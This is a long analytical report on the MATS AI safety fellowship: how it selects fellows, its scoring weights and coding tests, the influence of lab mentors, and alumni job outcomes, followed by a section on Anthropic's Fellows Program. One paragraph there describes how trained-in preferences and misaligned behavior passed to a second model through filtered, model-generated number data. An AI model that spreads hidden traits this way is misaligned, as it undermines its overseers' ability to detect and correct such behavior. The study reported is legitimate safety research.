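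Connectors are much harder to recognize. Interviewees most often said that several experts had to talk with a person, usually over weeks, to identify one. A few thought that a measure of general intelligence or a coding test would be enough. One suggested that MATS interview everyone who passed an initial screen, which might be more accurate and cost less than its tests and selection questions. Interviewing the 1,991 people who passed the first screen in Summer 2026 for half an hour each would have taken about 1,000 hours.

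Connectors develop slowly and produce little along the way, so yams and colleagues wanted MATS to be more like a residency than a bootcamp for them, and warned against judging them by short-term output. They also hoped some Iterators would grow into Connectors' roles with experience.

This decision is the clearest case of MATS citing employers' needs as a reason for whom it admits. MATS had already mostly turned to experiments by then, so the decision cannot have started that shift, though it may have sustained it.

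By then, MATS was also judging fellows partly by their prospects at the labs. It asked the mentors of that winter's cohort what each fellow could achieve within a year. MATS reported that, of the 56 fellows the mentors assessed, they thought 41 percent could get a job offer from a lab's safety team, 77 percent could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, and 16 percent could found a new safety organization.

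### Mentors who work for the labs

MATS chooses its mentors first and then admits fellows to suit them. For Winter 2023–24, it listed six considerations in choosing mentors, including how much a mentor's research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it was worth exploring in case it led to a new approach. The list did not include job openings for people with that training. MATS did consider how its choices would affect the wider field, because a program of about 60 fellows could noticeably change a field of roughly 500 technical researchers.

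For Winter 2024–25, MATS selected advisors, who selected mentors, who selected fellows. The fellows often selected their own projects. MATS called this a "chain of trust" and had input at every stage. An employer whose staff serve as advisors or mentors can therefore influence the later choices without telling MATS whom it wants to hire.

The best example of employers' influence is MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, in which 13 mentors, 11 from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, share one application. They want "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly", which is close to the definition of an Iterator.

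Anthropic starts the program with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other safety organizations pitch projects. Fellows can pitch ideas too. They then have about a week to try out projects and submit their preferences, and they start their assigned projects in the second week. The person who pitched a project becomes its main mentor and has the most say at its key milestones. Fellows therefore have a real choice, but mostly among questions that possible employers want answered.

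MATS tells applicants that people in the megastream often go on to work at places like Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI. It gives no numbers, and some fellows may have chosen the stream because they already hoped to work at one of them.

By late 2026, the 11 Anthropic mentors had their own stream. MATS's *Anthropic* describes a pitch session the company still runs and names the same three later employers.

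Other employers also propose most of the work in their streams. According to MATS, Redwood wants "fast empirical iterators and strategists" and assigns projects by default. One mentor, who plans to choose projects with colleagues from Google DeepMind, offers a fixed list and tells applicants not to expect to work on their own idea.

The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work, also chooses projects that fit its own research goals, so it too can train the kind of person it might hire. But Anthropic supplied 11 mentors to a single stream, more people than the center had on its permanent team in 2025. If an employer's influence depends on how many mentors it can provide, the labs will have far more influence than the center.

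Mentors may not be thinking about recruitment at all. When MATS surveyed its Winter 2023–24 mentors, the benefits they mentioned most often were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general, and advancing their own projects, rather than hiring. A lab researcher may propose an experiment simply to find out the result.

This weakens the demand explanation somewhat, because fellows could run a lab's experiments even if the lab had no vacancies. But the two motives are hard to separate, since a team with more experiments than it can run has good reason both to mentor fellows and to hire them.

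### Coding tests

In Winter 2023–24, MATS paid CodeSignal, a company that tests programmers, to screen applicants to its empirical streams. The suggestion came from Ethan Perez, the Anthropic researcher whom yams and colleagues later used as their main example of an Iterator. The test covered general programming, not machine learning.

MATS said it tested applicants' software skills because mentors found it costly to do so themselves. But it could afford to test only 20 to 32 percent of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to review every application to decide who would take the test.

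Forty percent of the accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15 percent of applicants. But mentors turned down some applicants with perfect scores, and two mentors took a disproportionate number of the lower-scoring fellows. One of these two had rejected an applicant with a perfect score and another with a near-perfect one, but later wished their applicants had more programming experience.

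Perez's role is a specific link between a lab employee and a change in admissions. It is unclear, though, whether Perez was thinking of the people Anthropic hires or just of fellows who could complete a project. The tests also began before MATS had finished asking employers what they needed.

Coding tests have since become a regular part of applying to MATS's Empirical track. For Winter 2027, everyone takes a 20-minute reasoning test when they first apply. Empirical applicants who pass the first stage then take one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, and the coding assessment lasts three to five hours. Applicants to every other track, including Theory, go straight on to choosing streams, so theorists don't have to pass a coding test unless they also want to be considered for Empirical.

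A poor coding score doesn't necessarily keep someone out. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a fellow's applications to both Empirical and Theory for Autumn 2026. The fellow had studied mathematics and computer science, written papers on mathematics and automated planning, and was working as a software engineering intern, but had no machine-learning experience to put on a résumé. The fellow's coding score was 435 out of 600, which seemed very low next to scores others had posted online. Eight of nine streams rejected the fellow, but OpenAI's accepted them after a 25-minute interview, mainly about research taste.

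### The 2026 selection score

Before Summer 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants. That summer, MATS reviewed applications centrally, using a language model to screen them and score them against written criteria. Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions dated 10 May 2026. Where its commentary contradicts its tables, the figures below follow the tables.

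Each applicant to the Empirical track received a score from 0 to 4. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution had three parts:

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Multiplying each of these by 0.35 gives its weight in the whole score. Machine-learning engineering counted for 17.5 percent (0.35 × 0.50), software engineering for 10.5 percent (0.35 × 0.30), and mathematics for 7 percent (0.35 × 0.20). Together, the two kinds of engineering counted four times as much as mathematics.

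Two hypothetical applicants have equally good research and soft skills. One is an excellent engineer who knows little mathematics, and the other is an excellent mathematician who has done little engineering.

| Component | Weight | Engineer's mark | Engineer's points | Mathematician's mark | Mathematician's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 0.500 | 3 | 1.500 | 3 | 1.500 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.175 | 4 | 0.700 | 1 | 0.175 |
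| Software engineering | 0.105 | 4 | 0.420 | 1 | 0.105 |
| Mathematics | 0.070 | 1 | 0.070 | 4 | 0.280 |
| Soft skills | 0.150 | 3 | 0.450 | 3 | 0.450 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 3.14 | | 2.51 |

The engineer leads by 0.63 points. Even a perfect mark for research would raise the mathematician only to 3.01.

This example assumes that both applicants' research was directly relevant to the streams they wanted. MATS multiplied the mark for research skills by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. If the mathematician's papers counted as distant, the research mark would fall from 3 to 1.8 and the total to 1.91.

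That reduction could easily decide the outcome. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, empirical applicants who went on to apply to streams averaged 2.46, while most of those who did not were in a group that averaged 1.78. The mathematician would be about average among the successful applicants if the research was relevant, but much closer to the unsuccessful ones if it was distant.

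It is unclear how MATS scored people who applied to Theory. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* describes a different score for the policy tracks, with analytical communication in place of technical execution, but mentions no equivalent for Theory. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an empirical score for all 2,203 applicants, whatever tracks they chose. Mathematics made up 7 percent of that score, so it would be a strange way to select mathematicians if MATS used it to filter people who had chosen only Theory.

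Most Theory applicants who passed the first screen never reached the stage of applying to particular streams, and the analysis doesn't explain why. Many had also chosen Empirical, so the empirical score may have kept some of them from advancing. MATS asks Theory applicants for evidence of difficult formal work, ideally something written that mentors can read.

MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* says that MATS chose the empirical weights "by judgment". The weights resemble what the labs asked for in their job advertisements, but there is no sign that MATS consulted the labs about them.

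### What the mentors wanted

The same analysis used a statistic called AUC to test whether the score identified the applicants mentors wanted. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant ranked by at least one stream has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant ranked by none. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

Among all applicants who chose Empirical, the score had an AUC of 0.82. That figure is partly circular, because MATS used the score to decide whose applications most mentors would see. Among applicants who reached the mentors, the AUC was 0.68, so the score was informative but far from decisive.

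MATS then worked out which weights would have best predicted the mentors' choices, using 480 of these applicants, of whom streams had ranked 65.

| Component | Weight MATS used | Weight that best fitted mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 50% | 57% |
| Machine-learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

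The mentors seem to have given mathematics about three times the weight it had in the formula. The zero weight for machine-learning engineering is less certain, partly because that skill overlaps with software engineering. Most of these applicants had also already passed a score that rewarded machine-learning engineering, so they may have differed too little in it for it to matter further. The fitted weights improved the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, which could be chance. Equal weights for all five components did as well as the weights MATS had chosen.

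Many of these applicants had also chosen Theory, and they counted as ranked if a theory stream listed them. This could have made mathematics look more useful for empirical research than it was. However, MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, which covers only streams open to empirical applicants, also shows the preference for mathematics.

| Group of streams | Research skills | Machine-learning engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
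|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | +0.81 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +1.16 | +0.21 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | +0.10 | +0.31 | +0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Control and oversight | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.49 | +0.15 | +0.46 |

A positive number means a higher mark made an applicant more likely to be on a stream's list, with the other marks held equal. For interpretability streams, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread of marks) in the mathematics mark multiplied the odds of being listed by about 3.2. For control and oversight, it multiplied them by only about 1.2. The commentary calls this second effect strongly negative, but the number in the table is slightly positive.

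Interpretability is classed as empirical research, but its mentors strongly favored mathematical ability. A mathematician could therefore do well in part of the Empirical track, but first had to get past a score that gave mathematics little weight. Since 2024, MATS has moved places from interpretability to oversight and control, where mentors cared more about software skills. If mentors' preferences were similar in earlier years, this shift made the program less welcoming to mathematicians, even without closing any theory streams.

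MATS's formula seems to have put more weight on engineering, and less on mathematics, than its mentors' choices did, so these results do not suggest that mentors forced engineering on MATS.

### Tests and later performance

A score that predicts whom mentors choose may not predict who does good research. One such score is the coding test, whose AUC for predicting admission was 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78 in the three cohorts before Summer 2026, according to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* This means that a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78 percent of the time. Reviewers could probably see the scores, so the scores may have predicted admission partly because reviewers used them.

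Fellows' coding scores were almost unrelated to their mentors' later ratings. The rank correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, on a scale from −1 to +1 where 0 means no consistent relationship and +1 means that both measures put everyone in the same order.

Only 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort had both a score and a rating, and almost all had passed a demanding selection process. If everyone admitted can code well, small differences in coding skill may not matter, even though a very weak programmer would struggle. Mentors rated knowledge of the field, research execution, understanding of AI safety and commitment to its aims, but did not rate software engineering separately. The test could therefore have predicted a skill that employers value without predicting these ratings.

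Coding scores were less useful in Summer 2026, when MATS used a different version of the test. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* puts their AUC for predicting whether an applicant would be ranked at 0.61, and they added little predictive value beyond the main score. MATS also let 14 people through because of exceptional coding scores. Streams ranked five of them (36 percent), compared with 19 percent of all empirical applicants at that stage, but with only 14 people, the difference could easily be luck.

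The analysis recommended dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, but MATS kept a coding assessment for Winter 2027. It may have done so because employers care about programming, but mentors also need fellows who can start experiments in the first week.

A five-hour research engineering test designed by Anthropic provides another check on MATS's main score. The megastream's mentors considered about 600 empirical applicants and invited roughly 80 to 112 to take the test. Among the 87 who completed it, the correlation between MATS's score and the test results was +0.05, according to *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* The plausible range was −0.17 to +0.26, so the true correlation could be slightly negative, zero or modestly positive.

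It might also have been stronger among applicants in general. The 87 had passed MATS's review and then the mentors' own, so their scores were fairly similar, and a measure that varies so little within a group cannot predict much about differences within it. The score may still have been useful for ruling out weak applicants.

The components also had weak correlations. Software engineering had the highest, at +0.15, and mathematics the lowest, at −0.17. The plausible range for each included zero. Still, one would expect this pattern from a test of research engineering, and an applicant who excelled at proofs would probably have gained little from that skill.

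MATS lists six of the 87 as receiving an offer from the megastream. These six averaged 32 on the test, compared with 22 for those the mentors rejected after it. About 23 of the rejected applicants appeared on another stream's list. For these places, at least, the labs' staff could choose applicants with their own test, so the labs did not have to persuade MATS to select engineers.

MATS could predict fellows' later ratings only roughly, even using all the information in their applications. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that the measures available for the three earlier cohorts explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings. Much of the rest may depend on the project and on how well the fellow and mentor work together, which nobody can observe until the program starts.

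### Months of working together

Employers most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, and a fellowship gives them a lot of it. A fellow who works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks puts in 480 hours. The mentor may spend only a dozen of those hours in meetings, but also sees the plans, the results and how the fellow responds when an experiment fails. A six-month extension adds about 26 weekly meetings.

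The outcomes for people trained by Neel Nanda suggest how much this experience can matter. In Summer 2026, 23 of his trainees also went through MATS's central review, which nine passed and 14 failed. Streams ranked five of the nine who passed (56 percent) and eight of the 14 who failed (57 percent), mostly through Nanda's separate selection process. Once a mentor had seen these people work, the central score made no visible difference to whether they were ranked. The group is small, and Nanda may value qualities that other mentors do not.

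References also give employers influence over admissions. In an analysis, MATS found that a reference from an AI safety organization predicted an applicant's selection better than any other type of reference, and recommended pointing such references out to mentors. These references may simply identify better applicants, but they also help people who already have a connection to an employer.

A mentor's endorsement helps decide which fellows can stay for the extension. A lab researcher who mentors a promising fellow can therefore keep working with them for up to another year before the lab offers a job. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a fellow calls the extension the perfect time to look for work and writes that MATS is happy for people to leave early for a full-time job. The extension's funding also lets fellows wait for a suitable safety position instead of taking the first well-paid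 job they find.

Some fellows return as mentors after being hired. Sara Price worked in machine learning, joined MATS in 2024, and now leads alignment training at Anthropic and mentors fellows in its stream. If labs mainly hire experimenters, and some of those experimenters return to choose and train the next fellows, the program may keep favoring experimenters even if employers make no new requests.

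Alumni also suggest that MATS helps them get hired partly by making them known. The 123 alumni surveyed in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* most often credited the program with giving them connections and strengthening their résumés, and less often with teaching them skills directly. Alumni chose whether to respond, and successful ones were probably more likely to. But if the respondents are right, employers' influence on who gets into MATS may matter more than their influence on what it teaches.

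Theorists can also benefit from working together, as they do at the Alignment Research Center, but a three-month program suits experimenters better. MATS expects theoretical work to take longer than empirical work, and it expects many theory fellows to keep refining their results after the program. However, fellows who want an extension must submit their work from the main phase for review. Experimenters can usually show results by then, while a mathematician who has spent the time looking for the right definition may have little to show despite good progress.

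## Where MATS alumni went

Most of the MATS alumni the program has tracked still work on AI safety. If employers' demand shaped the training, many of these alumni should hold the experimental jobs that employers were trying to fill. MATS's figures can't show whether they do, because they often combine jobs with PhDs and grant-funded research and never separate engineers from scientists.

All the available figures come from MATS.

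| Source | People covered | Method | Date | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni survey | First four cohorts | 72 replies (46%) | 2024 | 49% working or interning on alignment or control; 29% in independent research |
| Extension follow-up | 36 fellows in the spring 2024 extension | Survey and interviews with 18 (50%) | About December 2024 | 61% full-time on AI safety; 17% without work |
| Alumni survey | Cohorts up to Summer 2025 | 123 replies; no response rate | July–September 2025 | No reliable breakdown by employer |
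| Recruitment notices | Alumni from before 2025 | No explanation | Autumn 2025 and June 2026 | 80% in AI safety or security; 10% co-founded startups |
| MATS website | "Alumni" | No explanation | September 2026 | 75% in AI alignment, transparency and security |

### The first four cohorts

In 2024, MATS surveyed people who had taken part in the program from its winter 2021–22 pilot to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49 percent had jobs or internships in alignment or control. Another 29 percent were doing independent research, which depends on grants rather than an employer. One person (1.4 percent) worked on AI capabilities, the work of making AI systems more powerful.

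Among respondents who got past a first interview and gave details, 64 percent accepted a job offer. This figure leaves out everyone whom employers rejected earlier, so it does not measure a job-seeking alumnus's chance of finding work. It could also rest on very few people, since 16 acceptances among 25 people would produce it.

More than half of the alumni did not reply, which matters a great deal for the 49 percent figure. If 72 people were 46 percent of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 of them did not answer. About 35 of the 72 respondents worked or interned on alignment or control. The share among all 157 depends on what the other 85 were doing:

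Lowest possible share = 35 ÷ 157 = 22 percent

Highest possible share = (35 + 85) ÷ 157 = 76 percent

Neither extreme is likely. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to have such work, the true share would be about 36 percent. People who had left the field had less reason to answer, and those working on capabilities may have been reluctant to tell a safety program about it. But busy researchers at labs might also have ignored the survey.

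### After the 2024 extension

MATS followed a smaller group more closely, the fellows in its spring 2024 extension. The extension ran from April to July and took 36 of the 50 fellows who applied. Applicants needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding, generally from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, another donor to AI safety work. So the 36 had passed a second round of selection after getting into MATS.

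About five months after the extension, 18 of the 36 told MATS what they were doing. Eleven worked full-time on AI safety, four did some safety-related work, and three had no paid position. Six of the 18 were independent researchers, four were doing PhDs, one was building skills in another industry, and one had co-founded Decode Research, a safety organization.

MATS gave two figures for the share of alumni at established safety organizations, 6 percent (one person) in one place and about 17 percent (three people) in another. Three is more likely, because the categories then add up to 18.

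MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a frontier lab and then did so, although most had hoped to. One person took a technical job outside safety at a lab.

Mentors had been more optimistic about this cohort. They told MATS that 41 percent of the fellows they assessed, or about 23 people, could get an offer from a lab's safety team. The follow-up does not prove them wrong, because they were judging ability, and an offer also depends on vacancies, visas and whether the person applies. A fellow hired by a lab straight after the main phase would also have had little reason to join the extension.

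Five months may have been too soon. In the follow-up, MATS quoted Sara Price on the value of the extension. She now leads alignment training at Anthropic.

Sixteen fellows had answered another survey towards the end of the extension. Although MATS had by then turned mostly to experiments, at least 60 percent of the respondents worried about whether they were technically ready for the jobs they wanted. One concern was that top labs asked for three to five years of experience in software or machine-learning engineering. MATS acknowledged that the program did not seem to address such worries fully.

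MATS considered the three cases of unemployment a partial failure of its support for departing fellows. It proposed more career coaching, backup plans, preparation for job applications, and earlier attention to fellows with visa problems or skill gaps. These changes respond directly to the job market, but they mostly concern how fellows look for work and would not change the mix of research topics.

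### The 80 percent figure

When MATS recruited for its Winter 2026 cohort, it wrote that, of the alumni who had finished before 2025, 80 percent were working on AI safety or security and 10 percent had co-founded active startups in those fields. MATS (2026) was still using both figures in June. MATS does not explain in either notice how it learned what alumni were doing, how many people it counted, or how it treated those it could not trace.

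The first four cohorts had about 157 alumni, Winter 2023–24 had 63 fellows, and Summer 2024 had about 90, for a total of roughly 310. Eighty percent of that would be about 250 people, and 10 percent would be about 30. The real total is probably somewhat lower because a few people joined more than one cohort.

If MATS looked people up, it probably traced many more than the 46 percent who answered the 2024 survey, which would make the new figure more reliable. The figure would still depend on how MATS counted the people it couldn't find. For example, if it traced 280 of the 310 and 224 of them worked in safety, it could report 80 percent. But if none of the other 30 did, the true figure would be 72 percent.

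The 80 percent also may not be an employment rate, since "working on AI safety/security" could include independent researchers and PhD students. In the 2024 survey, jobs, internships and independent research together came to 78 percent, so the two results may be very similar despite their different headline numbers. The 80 percent probably includes the founders, so adding the two figures to get 90 percent would overstate how many alumni stayed in the field. Several alumni can start one company together, so the 30 founders may have started fewer than 30 companies.

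MATS reported that more than 200 of the alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research "and more". The list is open-ended, so the 200 could include people at dozens of smaller organizations. MATS gave no number for any single employer, so the share who went to the labs is unknown.

MATS changed the wording in other notices. While recruiting for Summer 2026, it wrote that it had trained 446 fellows and that about 80 percent of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, without mentioning the 2025 cutoff. A reader would naturally apply the percentage to all 446, which gives about 357 people, but many recent fellows were still in the extension or had only just left.

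By September 2026, MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* put the share at 75 percent. The page gives a total of 631 participants and lists many employers, including the research groups FAR.AI and Goodfire, the donor Coefficient Giving, and university labs at Berkeley and New York University. It does not show how many people each one hired.

The fall from 80 to 75 percent could mean that alumni left the field, or that MATS started counting people who were still looking for their first job. The second explanation would imply a lower rate among recent participants. Seventy-five percent of 631 is about 473. If about 250 of these came from the roughly 310 pre-2025 alumni, the other 223 came from about 321 later participants, or 69 percent of them. That lower rate would fit employers' complaint in late 2025 that they had too few people to supervise juniors. But some of the 631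 had barely finished the program, so a lower rate among recent participants would be normal even in a good job market.

MATS's longer-term career data also suggest that the 2024 survey missed many alumni who had gone into capabilities. The data show about eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role, compared with 56 to one in the survey if independent researchers count as working on safety. Some of the difference may reflect later career changes, but the survey's figure of 1.4 percent working on capabilities was probably too low.

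### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It did not publish a response rate, but about 450 people had taken part in the program by that autumn, so roughly 27 percent answered if MATS invited them all. MATS warned that the respondents were probably more engaged and successful than other alumni and that the results should be treated as an upper bound.

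MATS broke down the results for 106 respondents who had taken part since Summer 2023, grouped by the last phase they had joined.

| Last phase | Respondents | "AI safety org" | "Frontier lab" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 6 | 83% | 50% |
| Winter 2023–24 extension | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Summer 2024 | 11 | 100% | 91% |
| Summer 2024 extension | 12 | 100% | 67% |
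| Winter 2025 | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Winter 2025 extension | 20 | 90% | 70% |
| Summer 2025 | 15 | 100% | 87% |
| Summer 2025 extension | 18 | 94% | 100% |

The last column cannot be the share of alumni employed by frontier labs. All 18 Summer 2025 fellows in the extension appear under "frontier lab", though they had at most just finished the main phase when they answered. Seventeen of them also appear under "AI safety org".

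The overlap is just as large in the other rows. The percentages convert to 101 of the 106 respondents at safety organizations and 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 people must be in both columns (101 + 86 − 106 = 81). This might make sense if MATS counted a lab's safety team as a safety organization, but about four fifths of respondents would still have worked at labs.

MATS does not define either column. The second might include any connection with a lab, such as a mentor who works there, or MATS might have miscoded the answers. Blank answers cannot explain the high percentages, because MATS counted them as "no". The written summary puts 50 to more than 80 percent of respondents at AI safety organizations, while the table has 83 to 100 percent. Without definitions, the survey gives no usable estimate of how many alumni the labs hired.

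The columns on publications and funding are easier to believe. About 64 percent of the 106 had published something since MATS. About 77 percent of those whose last phase was in 2023 or 2024 had received funding after the program, compared with 25 percent of the later group. The earlier group had had more time to win grants, and at least some of them had needed outside money for the extension, so the difference may not reflect a move from grants to salaried jobs.

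### What alumni credited

The survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them.

| What helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Greater research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

MATS's written summary puts connections and a stronger résumé ahead of skills, but in the table skills come first and connections come third.

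The summary may have grouped résumés, connections and references, which all help an employer notice or trust a candidate. Alumni mentioned these 75 times in total, more than twice as often as skills. Some alumni gave more than one answer, so the 75 mentions came from fewer than 75 people.

Twenty-one alumni credited a reference, which fits what employers told MATS about relying on trusted colleagues. But skills were the most common single answer, so the survey is poor evidence that MATS matters more for whom it selects than for what it teaches. It is also hard to know how much weight to give any of these answers, because even the most common one came from only about a quarter of the 123 respondents, and people often can't tell whether they got a job because of a skill, a reference or something else.

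### Thirteen public profiles

MATS profiles only 13 alumni on its website, but the profiles give more detail about jobs than any of its surveys.

| Alumnus | Mentor at MATS | Organization | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johannes Treutlein | Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Alignment stress-testing |
| Nina Panickssery | Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Research scientist |
| Dan Valentine | Probably Ethan Perez | Anthropic | Member of technical staff; alignment and oversight |
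| Joseph Bloom | Neel Nanda | UK AISI | Head of Model Transparency |
| Cody Rushing | No mention | Redwood Research | AI control |
| Robert Krzyzanowski | No mention | Poseidon Research | Interpretability |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Evan Hubinger | Apollo Research | Chief executive |
| Jesse Hoogland | Evan Hubinger | Timaeus | Executive director |
| Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | No mention | WeaveMind | Founder |
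| Kay Kozaronek | No mention | AI Safety Connect | Brings together diplomats and AI safety experts |
| Naci Cankaya | Mauricio Baker | MIRI | Verification of AI agreements |
| Thomas Larsen | John Wentworth; Nate Soares | AI Futures Project | Researcher |
| Jay Bailey | No mention | Arcadia Impact | Current role unclear; formerly at UK AISI |

The first six people in the table do or lead mostly experimental research. The next four run organizations or are setting up new ones. Cankaya works on governance, and Larsen, who studied under two theorists, founded an advocacy group before joining the AI Futures Project. None of the profiles describes a job that is mainly proofs or conceptual arguments.

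One would expect roughly this if employers mainly wanted experimenters, but MATS chose these people to advertise the program. Hubinger mentored four of the 13, although MATS has had more than 100 mentors. Four of the 13 run or are founding organizations, whereas about 10 percent of pre-2025 alumni had co-founded startups. Some profiles are also old. Rushing's still describes an undergraduate who plans to continue a project "into the fall".

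Treutlein's career shows why the date of a survey matters. Treutlein joined MATS in Summer 2022, when Hubinger was at MIRI, and the two wrote a paper on the risks of models that predict the world. Treutlein then began a PhD at Berkeley and has worked at Anthropic since 2024 on alignment stress-testing, which is also the focus of the team Hubinger now leads. A survey five months after the program would probably have listed Treutlein as a PhD student, and a survey in 2025 as a lab employee.

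Treutlein says that MATS introduced him to Hubinger and that joining Hubinger's projects would have been harder otherwise. Their case could therefore be an example of training, a useful connection, or an employer hiring someone it already trusted, and readers couldn't tell which from the employer's name alone.

### Job titles and streams

MATS's published counts don't link alumni's streams to their later jobs, which is the information that would best test the demand explanation. If, for example, 80 percent of fellows from empirical streams found safety jobs within two years, compared with 40 percent from theory streams, MATS would have had a practical reason to move places towards experiments. If both groups did equally well, employers' demand would be a less convincing explanation.

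A mostly empirical program can report a high overall placement rate even if few or none of its theorists find jobs. In a cohort of 90 empirical fellows and 10 theorists where 80 percent of the empirical fellows found jobs, the overall rate would be 76 percent if 40 percent of the theorists also found jobs and 72 percent if none did.

MATS could make this comparison, because it knows which stream each fellow joined and many alumni publish their jobs. It would need to record when each person was hired, since hiring a theorist who had spent two more years training in machine learning would not show that the employer wanted theory. It would also need to count grants and PhDs separately from jobs. Otherwise, theorists who could not find employers might appear to be doing as well as experimenters with staff jobs.

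Separating engineers from scientists would be harder. Valentine's title at Anthropic is "member of technical staff", which could cover either role. Researchers would have to ask alumni how they spend their time, or classify them by their papers and code. The distinction would matter if the demand explanation is that labs mainly needed people to build experimental systems, but less if labs wanted people who could run experiments of any kind.

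### Applicants whom MATS turned down

A placement rate also depends on whom MATS admits. Kidd once put the acceptance rate at about 15 percent and described many rejected applicants as "very proficient researchers or engineers", some with experience in AI safety. For Summer 2026, MATS made offers to under 6 percent of applicants. As competition increases, more fellows may be people who could have found a safety job without the program.

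A fair estimate of the program's effect would compare fellows with similar applicants who were rejected. If 80 percent of fellows work in safety two years later, and 50 percent of equally good rejected applicants do too, the program may have raised the rate by 30 percentage points. If the figure for rejected applicants is 75 percent, the gain is only five points. MATS's review of its admissions, which includes 31 analyses covering five cohorts, reports nothing about the careers of rejected applicants.

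Alumni's accounts cannot replace this comparison. In the 2024 survey, 30 percent of respondents said they would have joined MATS without a stipend. People that committed might have entered the field without MATS, though perhaps more slowly or with less success.

Kidd stresses that MATS aims more to speed up careers than to convert people to AI safety. Kidd thinks that without MATS, junior researchers would realistically apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answers their emails, while organizations would still struggle to grow. If so, how soon people get a first job matters as much as whether they eventually get one. A fellow and an applicant who didn't take part might both be working at METR after three years. If the fellow got there 18 months earlier, a single survey at three years would show no effect from the program.

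A useful comparison could start with the 63 people on the Summer 2026 waiting list, who were probably much closer in ability to the 126 people with offers than the other 2,000 or so applicants were. Any who received a place afterward or joined a later cohort would have to be counted separately.

Even this comparison would be imprecise. Suppose 75 percent of the 126 and 60 percent of the 63 worked in safety a year later. The estimated difference would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 30 points. Combining three cohorts of the same size would reduce the margin to about 8 points.

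MATS also used a cutoff on the central selection score, passing roughly the top 600 applicants to the streams. Comparing applicants just above and below that cutoff would be much less useful. Streams almost never ranked anyone near the bottom of the 600, so hardly anybody on either side of the cutoff would have joined MATS.

A randomized trial would give clearer results. MATS could identify a group of equally suitable applicants, choose among them by lottery and follow everyone for several years. When a forum user suggested one, Kidd asked what MATS would gain from it and estimated that results would take 6 to 18 months. Kidd has also said that a capable independent team would be better placed to evaluate MATS than its own staff or donors, but that people with the necessary expertise are hard to hire.

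Testing the demand explanation would require comparing fellows with waitlisted applicants separately for theorists and experimenters. The waiting list includes enough of both to start. If waitlisted experimenters found jobs nearly as often as the fellows did, while waitlisted theorists rarely did, that would suggest employers want experimenters whether or not MATS has trained them.

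## Where alumni of other programs went, and how theorists fared

Anthropic has published the share of its fellows who went on to work there, a figure MATS has not published for any named employer. Anthropic's fellows are experimenters. Programs that train theorists have published much less about their alumni, so most of the evidence about theorists comes from individual careers.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

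Anthropic started the program in March 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, mainly mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety. It wanted each fellow to finish with a research paper as first or joint first author. In the previous year, its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators. Anthropic expected the program to speed up its own safety research and widen the pool of researchers in the field, but did not mention recruitment as a reason.

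By autumn 2026 more than 200 people had taken part, and the program had shrunk to four months. Anthropic says fellows work on "empirical research questions". Mentors pitch projects, fellows choose among them and help shape them, and each fellow has about $15,000 a month for computing. In one project, fellows had a language model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model developed the same preference, but only when both had started from the same base model. Misaligned behavior spread in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the data rigorously.

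Over 65 percent of the fellows have published work from the program, and over 35 percent of those in past cohorts later joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety. Thirty-five percent of all 200 fellows would be 70 people, but the real number is probably somewhat lower because some may still have been in the program. Anthropic says many others went to work on safety elsewhere but doesn't give a number.

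According to its hiring notice for the program, Anthropic made full-time offers to over 40 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts. If this percentage and the previous one describe the same people, about seven in eight of those who received offers accepted.

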